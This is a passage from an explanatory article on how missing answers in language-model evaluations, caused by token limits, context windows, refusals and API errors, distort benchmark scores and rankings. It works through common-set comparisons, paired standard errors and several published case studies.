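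The output limit may have affected the 12-disc puzzles, which remain in the revised paper. The prompt told models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. For 12 discs, writing the list once in the reasoning and again in the answer takes 81,900 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues also filtered out replies that did not follow the requested format, presumably including any that were cut off before the list of moves. The limit therefore explains the zeros above 12 discs and perhaps some failures at 12, but not the collapse at seven and eight.

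### Whose failure is it?

One can count a truncated reply against the model because the limit is part of the task. Other models finished within the same limit, and a lawyer who pays for 32,768 tokens of reasoning and gets no label has nothing to use. This is why Zhang and colleagues, who set out to measure usable decisions from a single attempt under fixed settings, count truncated replies as wrong.

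One can also blame the evaluator, who chose the limit. Verma's model went from one right answer to 1,229, though the model itself had not changed. A researcher who wants to know what a model can solve learns little from a reply that stopped halfway. If the company serving the model imposed the limit, the result depends partly on the choice of provider. Zhang and colleagues point to MathArena, a mathematics benchmark whose organisers consider rerunning a model through another provider in such cases.

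Whether the limit or the model is responsible for a cut-off answer depends on what the model was doing when it ran out of tokens. At 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B was partway through ordinary solutions to school problems, and another 256 tokens let it finish nearly all of them, so the limit was too low. A higher limit probably would not have helped nova-2-lite, which was repeating itself in Swahili.

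## Why scores on different items mislead, and what a common set corrects

When answers are missing, whatever the cause, the model's average covers fewer items. Suppose an evaluation has 100 short items and 100 long ones. Model A answers all 200 and gets 90% of the short items and 50% of the long ones right. Model B has a smaller context window, so it answers only the short items and gets 80% of them right.

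| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Short items | 90/100 | 80/100 |
| Long items | 50/100 | – |
| Answered-only score | 140/200 = 70% | 80/100 = 80% |
| Common-set score | 90/100 = 90% | 80/100 = 80% |

Model B leads by 10 points on answered-only scores, but Model A leads by 10 points on the common set, which consists of the 100 short items. A buyer who looked only at the answered-only scores would choose Model B, which is worse on the short items and can't process the long ones.

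### Where the reversal comes from

Model A's answered items include the common set and some extra items that Model B did not answer. The answered-only score is a weighted average of the scores on these two groups:

answered-only score = w × C + (1 − w) × E

A model's answered-only score is wC + (1 − w)E, where C is its score on the common set, E is its score on the extra items it answered, and w is the common set's share of all the items it answered. For Model A, this is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70. Model B answered no extra items, so w is 1 and its answered-only score equals C.

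Subtracting C from both sides shows how far the extra items move the score:

answered-only score − C = (1 − w) × (E − C)

For Model A the shift is 0.5 × (50 − 90) = −20 points, and for Model B it is zero. This turns Model A's 10-point lead on the common set into a 10-point deficit. The formula is exact for any set of scores. A model's score shifts a lot only if the extra items make up a large share of its answers and it does much better or worse on them than on the common set.

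### Three kinds of missing answers

Whether E differs from C depends on why the answers are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases.

Answers are missing completely at random if the chance of losing an answer has nothing to do with the item or the score. E and C then differ only by luck. This could happen if an evaluator shuffles the questions, sends 20 in each request, and the model sometimes runs out of tokens before the end of the batch. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), language models filled in questionnaires for batches of simulated students. When a reply broke off, the remaining students in the batch got no answers, and the share of missing data ranged from 14% for GPT to 35% for LLaMA. The paper attributes the losses to causes such as token exhaustion and treats them as completely random because an item's position had nothing to do with the answer to it.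 This argument is weaker for test questions, because a hard question uses more tokens, so a reply is more likely to break off there than on an easy one.

Answers are "missing at random", a confusing name, if the chance of losing one depends on something the evaluator has recorded, but not on the score after accounting for that. Answers lost when a prompt overflows the context window meet this definition, because the evaluator can count the prompt's tokens. Model B's losses depend entirely on length. An evaluator could normally correct for this by comparing items of the same length, but Model B answered no long items to compare.

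Answers are missing not at random if the chance of losing an answer depends on the score it would have received, even among items that look alike in the evaluator's records. Truncated reasoning is the typical example. Two mathematics problems may have equally long prompts, but the harder one needs more working, so the model's response is more likely to reach the output limit. The model would also have been more likely to get that problem wrong, so leaving it out makes the score on answered items too high.

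*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) avoided this kind of loss. It gave eight models 500 problems from each of two mathematics collections. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reached the length limit on 37 problems in one collection and none in the other. The program could still read an answer in every reply, so the researchers kept the truncated ones. They warned that excluding those replies would mainly remove long chains of reasoning.

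An evaluator can check whether losses are completely random by testing whether they are related to any recorded variable. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, tested whether its losses were related to the model, subject, item difficulty or response length. The results suggested that the losses were not completely random. About 5% of the answers in one experiment were unreadable, and failed API calls removed 28% of the answers in parts of another.

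Checks like this cannot show whether an answer's chance of being lost also depends on the score it would have received. Survey researchers can rarely recover missing answers, but someone testing a language model can often raise the token limit and rerun the lost items.

Hung concludes that data in the study of AI preferences are not missing at random, because the gaps occur in only three models and have two causes. This concentration rules out completely random losses, but it doesn't by itself show that they depend on the answers, because the losses could depend only on the model, which the evaluator knows. A better argument is that the answers themselves caused one of the gaps. In one of the five formats, every scored answer from Claude was exactly zero, which left no differences between outcomes to analyse.

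### How to build a common set

1. List the planned items and the models to compare.
2. Define a usable response, preferably before seeing any scores, and apply the same definition to every model.
3. Set R to 1 or 0 in each cell of the table, using the reply and its stop reason.
4. If the evaluation repeats each item, decide how many runs must be usable for the cell to count.
5. Keep the items where R is 1 for every model.
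6. Average each model's scores over those items, and report how many items remain out of how many planned.

The definition of a valid reply can matter as much as the token limit. Kauk accepted a reply if it contained a data record with an estimate, an upper and a lower bound, one of four listed causes and an explanation. The estimate and bounds had to lie between 0 and 1. Of the 3,220 valid replies, 419 had other text around the record. If Kauk had rejected these, the share of valid replies would have fallen from 96.7% to 84.1%.

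A lenient rule is fair if it covers every model. *Seeking in Space* (2026), which tests how models explore a space to answer questions about it, allows every model two departures from the required format. If the final message is empty but the model's reasoning consists of a well-formed reply, the program uses that reply. It also accepts an answer that omits the name of the action the model was taking.

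The same benchmark excludes a whole model from the ranking, rather than individual items, in any setting where truncation or overflow affects more than 15% of the model's responses. It excluded Gemma-4, for example, in a setting where 29.5% of the model's runs overflowed the context window.

When each item is run several times, a strict rule keeps a cell only if every run was usable, and a lenient rule keeps it if at least one run was. The strict rule would have removed only 22 cells in Kauk, but the difference between the rules can be large if one model fails often.

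In the second run of *The LALA Benchmark*, each model received about ten rewordings of each of 222 questions. The Ministral reasoning model gave no usable answer to 757 of its 2,131 prompts, including every version of 23 questions. With these failures counted as zero, it scored 19.3%, compared with 27.9% for Ministral Instruct, a model of the same size. On the 199 questions where the reasoning model had at least one usable answer, it scored higher than Instruct, 29.8% to 28.3%.

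The two models' averages still don't cover quite the same prompts. Roughly 530 of the 757 failures were on the 199 remaining questions, so the reasoning model's average covers fewer rewordings than Instruct's. If the reasoning model tended to fail on the harder rewordings, this could explain some or all of its 1.5-point lead. Comparing the models only on the individual rewordings both answered would remove this mismatch in prompts.

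An evaluator can also match one model's answers under two conditions. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) put 62 questionnaire items to five models in three languages, four times each. An item counted towards a comparison of two languages only if the model had given a valid answer in both. Of 3,720 planned answers, nine were missing. The study argues that missing answers can shrink a comparison but can't by themselves create a difference between languages. Matching does prevent differences caused by comparing different items, but the result can still be biased if whether an answer is missing depends on what it would have been.

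### Why shared items make the comparison more precise

A common set also reduces random error in the comparison between models. Some items are easy for most models and others are hard for most, so two models' scores on the same items tend to rise and fall together. If an evaluation happens to include many hard items, both averages fall, and the difference between them changes less than it would if the models were scored on different items.

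Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas. Variance measures how much a result would change if the evaluator drew a new sample of items. If s_A and s_B are the two models' scores on an item and n is the number of items, the variance of the difference between their averages is

unpaired: (Var(s_A) + Var(s_B)) / n

paired: (Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 × Cov(s_A, s_B)) / n

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the models tend to get the same items right. The unpaired formula treats the two averages as if they came from separate samples of items.

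Suppose Models A and B gave these results on the 100 short items:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 78 | 12 |
| Model A wrong | 2 | 8 |

Model A has 90 right and Model B has 80, as before. The variances are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Both models were right on 78% of the items, and if their results were unrelated we would expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, so the covariance is 0.06. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance of the difference, is then

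unpaired: √(0.25 / 100) = 0.050

paired: √((0.25 − 0.12) / 100) = 0.036

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the 10-point difference. The unpaired interval runs from 0.2 to 19.8 points and the paired one from 2.9 to 17.1. The models had the same result on 86 items, so only the other 14 help show which is better. Model A did better on 12 of those and Model B on 2, but the unpaired calculation can't use this item-by-item comparison.

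If the two variances are equal, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a share equal to the correlation between the scores. At a correlation of 0.5 it falls by half, so a paired comparison is as precise as an unpaired one with twice as many items. (Miller's worked example reports a reduction of only a third at this correlation, but that is a slip. With the variances and covariance given there, the formula takes 1/6 down to 1/12, not 1/9.)

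Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron (2025), in *Humains-Junior*, compared their company's small model with GPT-4o on 500 questions about documents, matching the responses by question and document. GPT-4o scored 73.5% and the small model 72.7%. The paired standard error of the difference was 2.0 points, which gave an interval from −3.1 to +4.7 points. The two percentages alone would give a standard error of about 2.8 points. Not all of that reduction comes from pairing, because each score was an average over three judges, and such averages vary less than right-or-wrong marks.

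Miller's unpaired formula also works when two developers test their models on different random subsets of the questions. But the questions a model answers within a token limit aren't a random subset, so the formula gives a standard error for a difference that may itself be wrong, like Model B's 10-point lead.

Both formulas require the items to be independent. Repeated answers to the same question are not independent, so Miller averages them and treats the question as a single observation. Questions about the same passage are also related. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for this made the standard error about three times as large.

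### NoCha: books that did not fit and books that Gemini refused

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) includes an early comparison on a common set. Its benchmark, NoCha, contains 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, nearly all of them recent novels. One claim in each pair is true, and the other is a slightly altered, false version. The model gets the whole book and one claim at a time. It earns credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly, so guessing would score 25%.

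The books run from 49,000 to 336,000 tokens, so many didn't fit into the models' context windows. Karpinska and colleagues reported each model's score on the pairs it had labelled and also on the 354 pairs that all six closed models had labelled. (They left out the open-weight models, which would have reduced the common set to just over 100 pairs.) Subtracting the common set from each model's total gives its score on its other pairs:

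| Model | Context window (tokens) | Answered-only | Common set | Other answered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 344/617 = 55.8% | 206/354 = 58.2% | 138/263 = 52.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 200,000 | 463/937 = 49.4% | 180/354 = 50.8% | 283/583 = 48.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | 247/514 = 48.1% | 171/354 = 48.3% | 76/160 = 47.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200,000 | 384/937 = 41.0% | 144/354 = 40.7% | 240/583 = 41.2% |
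| GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 | 248/617 = 40.2% | 142/354 = 40.1% | 106/263 = 40.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1 million | 176/515 = 34.2% | 124/354 = 35.0% | 52/161 = 32.3% |

The models rank in the same order on both scores. GPT-4o has the largest shift, which the formula gives as 263/617 × (52.5 − 58.2) = −2.4 points. Its lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro grows from 7.7 points to 9.9 on the common set. The unchanged order is weak evidence about fourth and fifth place, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only two more of the 354 pairs right than GPT-4 Turbo.

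The Gemini models have by far the largest context windows but answered the fewest pairs. Google's API returned a "prohibited content" error for about 48.6% of the claims, probably because of copyright. The Claude models missed only the 64 pairs about the five books longer than 200,000 tokens.

The 128,000-token windows of the two GPT models removed 384 pairs from the common set and left 617. Claude answered all of those too, so Gemini's refusals must have removed the 263 of them that are missing from the common set. GPT-4o's lower score on those 263 pairs can't come from books that were too long for some models, because the books fitted into every window. The difference of 5.7 points is small enough to be chance.

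The 800-token output limit that Karpinska and colleagues set had almost no effect. They asked for an explanation before the answer, and in early trials some explanations were so long that they left no room for the answer. The researchers then asked for one paragraph at most. After that, an explanation left no room for the answer only three times, and each time the program found the label in the explanation. The program marked replies with neither "true" nor "false" as wrong, not missing.

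The scores changed so little because the extra pairs were about as hard as the common ones. Karpinska and colleagues found no clear link between a book's length and the difficulty of its claims. Claude 3 Opus fell from 56.8% on books of up to 75,000 tokens to 48.5% on books between 75,000 and 127,000, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well or slightly better on longer books. Genre made a clearer difference, with the six models averaging 56.4% on historical fiction and 38.8% on speculative fiction. A context window that excluded mostly fantasy novels could therefore have changed the scores more.

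Leaving out unanswered pairs affected the models' order. If unanswered pairs had counted as failures, Claude 3 Opus would have led with 46.3% of the 1,001 pairs, and GPT-4o would have come third with 34.4%. The NoCha website's leaderboard lists each model's accuracy with the numbers of correct and attempted pairs. Readers can use these numbers to calculate a model's score over all pairs, but not its score on the common set, which requires knowing which pairs each model attempted.

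### MultivationBench: a score that could not change

Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *MultivationBench*, used a common set to check whether one model's missing answers had distorted a ranking. They asked eight models 16,092 questions about why characters acted as they did in 1,000 stories told in images and text. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small Microsoft model, couldn't handle as many images as the longest stories contain, so they recalculated every score on the 14,180 questions that all eight models had answered. Each score below is the percentage of questions for which the model chose exactly the right set of options.

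| Model | Answered-only | Common set |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 39.22 | 39.22 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 35.72 | 36.09 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 32.60 | 33.48 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.77 | 32.53 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 30.31 | 30.28 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 29.10 | 29.10 |
| o4-mini | 26.61 | 27.29 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B | 8.22 | 8.58 |

No model changed rank on this measure or on F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers. Chung and colleagues also tested the differences between models on the common set, keeping all the questions from one story together. On each measure, 26 of the 28 pairs of models differed by more than chance would explain.

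Phi-3.5-Vision has the same score in both columns, and the same F1 score, 36.21. The common set can't contain any question it didn't answer, and appears to contain every question it did, since the paper uses the same 14,180 questions as Phi-3.5-Vision's own set in another comparison. If so, w is 1, and the answered-only score equals the common-set score by definition. Chung and colleagues take the identical scores as a sign that the missing questions don't affect the model's position, but the scores would be identical however well it would have done on those questions. (Phi-4-Multimodal's score in the table is also unchanged, but its F1 score rises from 42.79 to 43.03, so its set of questions did change.) The evidence that the ranking is stable comes from the other models, whose scores moved by less than a point.

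Phi-3.5-Vision also left fewer questions unanswered than the paper suggests, 1,912 in all. The main results give it no score on long stories, which account for 4,776 questions. But the common set has 14,180 questions, and short and medium stories have only 11,316, so the model must have answered at least 2,864 about long stories. Each question comes with only the images up to that point in the story, so the model could presumably answer the early ones. Its score in the main results is 27.7%, apparently from short and medium stories alone, compared with 29.1% on all the questions it answered.

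The other models' scores suggest that the lost questions were harder. If Grok-4.1-Fast answered all 16,092 questions, its score on the 1,912 lost questions works out to about 26% by the weighted-average formula, compared with 32.5% on the common set. The lost questions are 12% of the total, so they lower its overall score by only 0.8 points. Phi-3.5-Vision would probably have scored lower on them too, which would put its score on the full benchmark somewhat below 29.1%.

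## How the common set shrinks as models are added

MultivationBench's common set kept 88% of the questions, because the other seven models apparently answered every question that Phi-3.5-Vision answered. When several models fail to answer different items, the common set can be far smaller than the set any one of them answered.

### Calculating the size

Suppose an evaluation has n items and model j has no answer for a share m_j of them. The size of the common set depends on how much the missing items overlap across models.

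Losses are nested if each model loses only items that every model with a higher loss rate also loses. Only the highest loss rate then matters:

nested: n × (1 − max m_j)

Losses are independent if knowing that one model lost an item tells us nothing about whether another did. Model j answers an item with probability 1 − m_j, and all k models answer it with the product of these probabilities, so the average size is

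independent: n × (1 − m_1) × (1 − m_2) × … × (1 − m_k)

Losses are disjoint if no two models lose the same item. Every loss then removes a new one:

disjoint: n × (1 − sum of m_j), or zero if this is negative

A common set can't be larger than the nested size or smaller than the disjoint size. With 1,000 items and models that each lose 5%, the formulas give:

| Models | Nested | Independent | Disjoint |
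|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 950 | 774 | 750 |
| 10 | 950 | 599 | 500 |
| 20 | 950 | 358 | 0 |
| 50 | 950 | 77 | 0 |

A smaller common set makes every comparison less precise, because the standard error is proportional to 1/√n. Cutting the common set from 1,000 items to 599 raises the standard error by 29%, and cutting it to 500 raises it by 41%. In the earlier paired example, the per-item difference had a variance of 0.13. If the variance is the same on the remaining items, the 95% interval is about ±2.3 points with 1,000 items, ±2.9 with 599, and ±8.2 with the 77 that fifty models would share.

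### Which losses overlap

Losses from context windows tend to be nested, because a prompt that overflows a one-million-token window also overflows a 200,000-token window unless the two tokenizers give very different counts. In NoCha, adding the Claude models to a comparison between the two GPT models removed no pairs from the common set, while adding the Gemini models removed 263 because of their refusals.

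Losses from output limits overlap less reliably. A hard problem tends to need long working from every model, so losses often overlap, but a model may also get stuck on an item that another solves quickly. Even a single model could lose somewhat different items from run to run if its replies end close to the limit. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) sampled 16 replies to each question from each of six models and measured how much reasoning continued after accuracy had peaked. The amount varied substantially between replies by the same model to the same question.

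Two published comparisons report how many items their models had in common. Neither lost items to a token limit, but the common set is calculated the same way whatever caused the missing items.

In *OCTAVE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build browser games from 180 written specifications. They tested 11 combinations of a model and a coding tool. To count as usable, a game's files had to exist and GPT-6 Astra had to judge from the source code alone that the game could run. Each agent had 120 minutes per game, but only 10 of the 394 failures came from runs that reached this limit.

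Each of the eleven combinations lost between 13.3% and 26.7% of the 180 tasks, and 103 tasks remained in common. About 15 tasks would have remained if the losses had been independent, and 132 if they had been nested, so the losses overlapped heavily. All 394 losses fell on the other 77 tasks, an average of about five combinations per task.

The overlap kept the common set large enough to use, but its 103 tasks were not typical. Games for those tasks met 43.2% of the requirements in the specifications, compared with about 37% for the other usable games. For their main results, Li and colleagues kept all 180 tasks and scored unusable games as zero.

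Wang (2025), in *Reasoning on Multiple Needles In A Haystack*, started with 1,582 questions that required a model to combine two passages hidden in a long text. To exclude questions a model could answer from memory, Wang kept a question for a model only if the model answered it correctly with the supporting documents and incorrectly without them. This left between 594 and 886 questions per model, but only 129 were kept for all six models.

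| | Items | Models | Disjoint | Independent | Nested | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCTAVE | 180 | 11 | 0 | 15 | 132 | 103 |
| Multiple needles | 1,582 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 594 | 129 |

Wang's result is much further below the nested size, probably because the filter removes both the questions that a model with broad knowledge can answer from memory and the questions that a weak model can't answer even with the documents. The filter left GPT-4o with the fewest questions, though it was one of the stronger models.

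With 129 questions instead of 594, the standard error more than doubles. Wang therefore studied the effect of input length on the questions each model answered and used the shared questions as a check. Accuracy fell with longer inputs on both sets. But the finding that open models declined more steeply than commercial ones comes from comparing models on different questions.

### Comparing models two at a time

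An evaluator can keep more items by building a separate common set for each pair of models. In OCTAVE, these pairwise sets contained 121 to 152 tasks, with a median of 137. With 137 tasks, the standard error is about 13% smaller than with the 103 tasks that all the combinations shared. The pair with 152 tasks must be GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, because no other combination passed that many. GPT-5.5 passed exactly 152, so it must have failed every task that GPT-6 Astra failed, which makes their losses fully nested.

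The drawback is that each pair is compared on a different group of items, so the results may not fit together. Suppose three models face three groups of 100 items, and each model loses one whole group:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 70 right | 60 right | – |
| Group 2 | – | 70 right | 60 right |
| Group 3 | 60 right | – | 70 right |

Group 1 is the only group that models A and B both answered, and A leads there by 10 points. On group 2, B leads C by 10 points, and on group 3, C leads A by 10 points. No ranking agrees with all three comparisons. Each comparison is correct for its own items, but the models are good at different things and no pair was compared on all the items.

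A cycle like this can't happen on a single common set. Each model then has one average, and the averages can always be put in order. The differences also add up: A's lead over B, plus B's lead over C, plus C's lead over A, must equal zero. In the example they add up to 30 points. An evaluator can calculate this sum for any three models, and a sum too large to be chance means that the pairs' items are not comparable. (Some ranking methods combine all the pairs into one order, but they need further assumptions.)

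Differing items can distort a comparison even without a cycle. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) compared the code fixes of newer and older models from the same developer. There were 71 tasks that both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 had solved, and 56 that both DeepSeek V3.2 and DeepSeek R1 had solved. Only 30 tasks were in both groups, so if one developer's models appeared to improve more than the other's, the difference might come from the tasks.

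The shared tasks can also come mostly from one project. Of the 71 tasks that both Claude models solved, 57 came from Django, a framework for building websites. Half of the 62 that only Opus 4.6 solved came from SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics. The reference solutions used a median of 235.0 mebibytes of memory on the shared tasks and 174.6 on those that only Opus 4.6 solved. Such a difference could affect the result of a study of how efficiently the fixes run.

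### How a third model changes the result for two others

A single common set avoids cycles, but it makes the comparison between two models depend on which others are in the table. Suppose Models A and B both answer 100 short and 100 long items:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Short items | 85/100 | 75/100 |
| Long items | 45/100 | 65/100 |
| All items | 130/200 = 65% | 140/200 = 70% |

Model B leads Model A by 5 points. The evaluator then adds Model C, whose context window holds only the 100 short items. The common set shrinks to those items, and A now leads B by 10 points, 85% to 75%, although neither has given a new answer. On a public leaderboard, A could overtake B because somebody submitted a small, unrelated model.

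With pairwise common sets, an evaluator would still compare A and B on all 200 items, whatever C did. Unless every model answers every item, the evaluator has to choose between comparisons that other models can't affect and comparisons that always fit into one ranking.

### Dropping a model to save items

If one model loses many items, the evaluator can remove that model instead. This brings back only the items that no other model lost. Removing one of the ten models that lose 5% each brings back 50 items if the losses are disjoint and about 32 if they are independent. If the losses are nested, it brings back none, because the other nine lost the same 50 items.

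The common set also can't be larger than the number of usable items for the model with the fewest. In *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), a study of 16 models that process images, the number of usable items per model ranged from 60 to 469, depending partly on whether the model had succeeded at two preliminary tasks. A common set for all 16 could contain at most 60 items. Without Gemma-4-12B, the model with 60, the maximum would be 136.

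Karpinska and colleagues left the open-weight models out of NoCha's common set, which kept 354 pairs in the set instead of just over 100 and nearly halved the standard errors. Phi-3-mini had labelled only 247 pairs with the standard prompt and Command R only 445. GPT-4o labelled 617, although all three models have the same advertised window of 128,000 tokens. The open-weight models all scored below chance on the pairs they did label, so the comparison lost little by excluding them. The results still include their scores on the pairs they answered.

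*LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tested whether models correctly mark where blocks of code begin and end in formatted text, using 4,179 prompts and an output limit of 7,168 tokens. Lee and Kang excluded Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which reached the limit on 803 replies (19.2%), because having fewer complete replies from it would have weakened comparisons within subgroups. They kept Gemini-2.5-Flash, which reached the limit on 503 (12.0%). The other eight models lost 105 replies in total.

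Lee and Kang scored each model on its own complete replies, but their counts also show what a common set would have cost:

| Models included | Smallest possible common set | Largest possible common set |
|---|---|---|
| Eight, without either Gemini model | 4,074 | 4,145 |
| Nine, with Flash | 3,571 | 3,676 |
| Ten, with Flash and Flash-Lite | 2,768 | 3,376 |

Adding Flash would raise the standard error by only 6 or 7%, which is worth accepting to include a widely used model. Adding Flash-Lite as well would raise it by a further 3 to 14%, depending on how many items both models failed to answer.

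The Gemini models' losses also depended on another model in the study. Lee and Kang chose a limit of 7,168 tokens because it was the most that fit in the window of Gemma-2-9B, which holds about 8,000 tokens including the prompt. Gemma reached the limit on only six replies. Dropping Gemma and raising the limit might have saved many of the Gemini replies, but not all, because Gemini sometimes repeated a single character until its tokens ran out.

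Dropping models can also remove the comparison a study was designed to make. Hung dropped three of eight models to get a complete table, which left 1,875 of the 3,000 cells (62.5%). The dropped models were Hermes, with 114 of the 158 missing answers, Claude, with 39, and Llama, with 5.

Each model had 375 cells, covering five question formats, 15 outcomes such as shutdown or loss of memory, and five repeats. Llama was missing scores in five cells, and Hung dropped the whole model, discarding its other 370 scores and leaving 1,875 cells across five models. If the five gaps were all in one outcome, dropping that outcome instead would have kept all six models and 2,100 cells. If they were in two outcomes, dropping both would have kept 1,950. If they were in three or more, dropping Llama kept more cells.

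Hung included both Llama and Hermes to see whether later training shapes a model's stated preferences. Neither was in the complete table, so Hung compared them on the incomplete data. Their preferences had almost no correlation (0.05), but Hung could not tell whether the models really differed or whether Hermes's few usable answers were mostly noise.

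## How a common set can still mislead

On a common set, every model's average covers the same items, so a gap between two models can't come from scoring them on different items. But an evaluator usually wants to know which model is better across all the planned items, and the gap there may be larger, smaller or reversed.

### The error in the gap

For each planned item, let C be 1 if the item is in the common set and 0 if it isn't. Let Y1 and Y2 be the two models' scores, including the scores they would have received on the lost items with enough tokens to finish. E stands for an average over the planned items. By the definition of covariance,

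Cov(C, Y1 − Y2) = E[C × (Y1 − Y2)] − E[C] × E[Y1 − Y2]

E[C] is P(C = 1), the share of items in the common set. Since C is 0 for every other item, the first term on the right equals P(C = 1) times the average gap on the common set, written E[Y1 − Y2 | C = 1]. Dividing both sides by P(C = 1) gives

E[Y1 − Y2 | C = 1] − E[Y1 − Y2] = Cov(C, Y1 − Y2) / P(C = 1)

The left side is the gap on the common set minus the gap on all items. It is zero only if the covariance is zero, which means that the gap between the models is unrelated to whether an item is in the common set. The same error can also be written in a form that is easier to work out by hand:

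error = share of items lost × (gap on common set − gap on lost items)

In the earlier example, adding a third model removed the long half of the items from the comparison. Model A led Model B by 10 points on the short items and trailed by 20 on the long ones. Leaving out the long items therefore causes an error of 0.5 × (10 + 20) = 15 points, which turns A's 5-point deficit on all items into a 10-point lead.

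The common set can be much easier than the full set without changing the gap between two models' scores. If both models score 20 points higher on it, both scores are too high, but the difference between them is right. Excluding the missing items distorts the gap when it raises one model's score more than the other's.

The formula also shows that missing answers can by themselves create a difference between two languages on matched items, contrary to the argument in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Suppose a model scores 10 points higher in French on half the items and 10 points lower on the other half, so the languages are level overall. If the missing answers are mostly in the second half, the matched items show a lead for French. In that study the error must be tiny, because almost no answers were missing.

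An evaluator can avoid the error by limiting the claim to the common set. Hung does this after dropping the incomplete models, and says the remaining subset can be used to answer a narrower question than the original design could.

### Seventy-two lost questions

An evaluator needs scores for the lost items to calculate the error, but those scores are rarely available. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) recovered them by fixing the fault and rerunning those items.

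The study compares methods for getting better answers from small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems, so each column of its table is a method rather than a model. In chain of thought, the model writes out one solution, while in Best-of-N it writes eight, reads them all and picks the best. Mirzaei had divided a server's memory among 32 simultaneous requests, which left 4,096 tokens for each. That was enough for every method except Best-of-N, whose last prompt contains all eight solutions. The server returned an error for 151 requests where the solutions were long.

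Harder problems have longer solutions, so the failures removed mostly hard questions. With the smallest model and problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics, 78 of the 150 questions survived. Mirzaei then gave each request 16,384 tokens and reran the missing questions. Subtracting the survivors from the full results gives the scores on the other 72:

| Questions | Chain of thought | Best-of-N | Gap (points) |
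|---|---|---|---|
| 78 survivors | 53/78 = 67.9% | 59/78 = 75.6% | 7.7 |
| 72 lost | 18/72 = 25.0% | 28/72 = 38.9% | 13.9 |
| All 150 | 71/150 = 47.3% | 87/150 = 58.0% | 10.7 |

Scoring only the 78 questions both methods answered raised both scores by about 20 points but narrowed the gap by only 3. The formula gives the same change: 72/150 × (7.7 − 13.9) = −3.0. Comparing the methods on these questions would have avoided the unfairness of scoring Best-of-N on an easier set, but would still have understated the gap by more than a quarter.

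The Best-of-N column probably shows the score for the most common of the eight answers, not the one the model picked. Mirzaei found that the analysis program had been scoring the most common answer by mistake. In the corrected results, Best-of-N gets 46.7% and the most common answer gets 58.0%, the same figure as in the table. The arithmetic still holds, but the table seems to compare a single solution with a vote among eight, so it is not evidence that Best-of-N beats chain of thought.

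Another result changed in the opposite direction, reaching significance at the 0.05 level on all 150 questions but not on the same 78. Reflexion is a method in which the model checks its answer and tries again if the check indicates an error. Mirzaei tested a forced version, which always reflects and retries three times, against a vote among repeated samples with the same token use. Forced Reflexion was 11.1 points behind the vote on the 78 questions, with a p-value of 0.143 after adjustment for the number of methods tested. On all 150 questions, it was 8.9 points behind, with a p-value of 0.043.

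The deficit shrank but became statistically significant, because nearly doubling the number of questions cuts the standard error by about 28% if the scores vary as much as before. The two figures imply a deficit of roughly 6.5 points on the missing questions. Leaving out the same questions made one gap look too small and another too large, so an evaluator can't tell the direction of the error just from knowing that the remaining questions are easier.

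### When the common set changes the verdict

The rerun fixed the failed requests, but a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply still cut off some MATH-500 solutions before the final answer. Methods that produce a single answer lost up to 16% of their answers this way, while methods that vote among several solutions lost under 1%, because only some of the solutions have to finish.

In the main analysis, Mirzaei counted unreadable answers as wrong. A second analysis kept only the questions for which every method and every repeated sample had a readable answer. The table shows each method's lead over repeated sampling at equal cost, for the results whose statistical significance changed between the two analyses. In Plan-and-Solve, the model writes a plan before answering, and in Self-Refine, it criticises and rewrites its answer.

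| Model size | Method | All 150 questions | Common set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Best-of-N | −8.1 (p = 0.041) | −6.9 on 84 (p = 0.564) |
| 3B | Plan-and-Solve | +4.9 (p = 0.279) | +8.5 on 101 (p = 0.018) |
| 7B | Best-of-N | −2.4 (p = 0.411) | +2.7 on 109 (p = 0.024) |
| 7B | Self-Refine | −6.3 (p = 0.018) | −4.5 on 109 (p = 0.058) |

With the largest model, Best-of-N is slightly behind on the full set but significantly ahead on the common set. Both results can hold only if it was about 16 points behind on the 41 questions outside the common set. A reader would recommend the method from the common-set result alone, but not from the full result alone.

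Counting unfinished answers as wrong penalises the single-answer methods, while restricting the comparison to the common set drops the longer and harder questions. Neither analysis therefore gives the result that would be obtained without a token limit. Mirzaei treats any difference that appears in only one of them as suggestive.

### Too easy to tell the models apart

If the hard items disappear, the remaining ones may be so easy that every model scores the same. *Retrieved but not ranked* (Rashid and Kellis, 2026) tested whether showing a model a related problem helps it solve competition mathematics. DeepSeek-v4-flash attempted 210 problems three times: with no help, with a misleading problem that only looked similar, and with an equivalent problem and its solution. Each attempt had a limit of 32,768 tokens.

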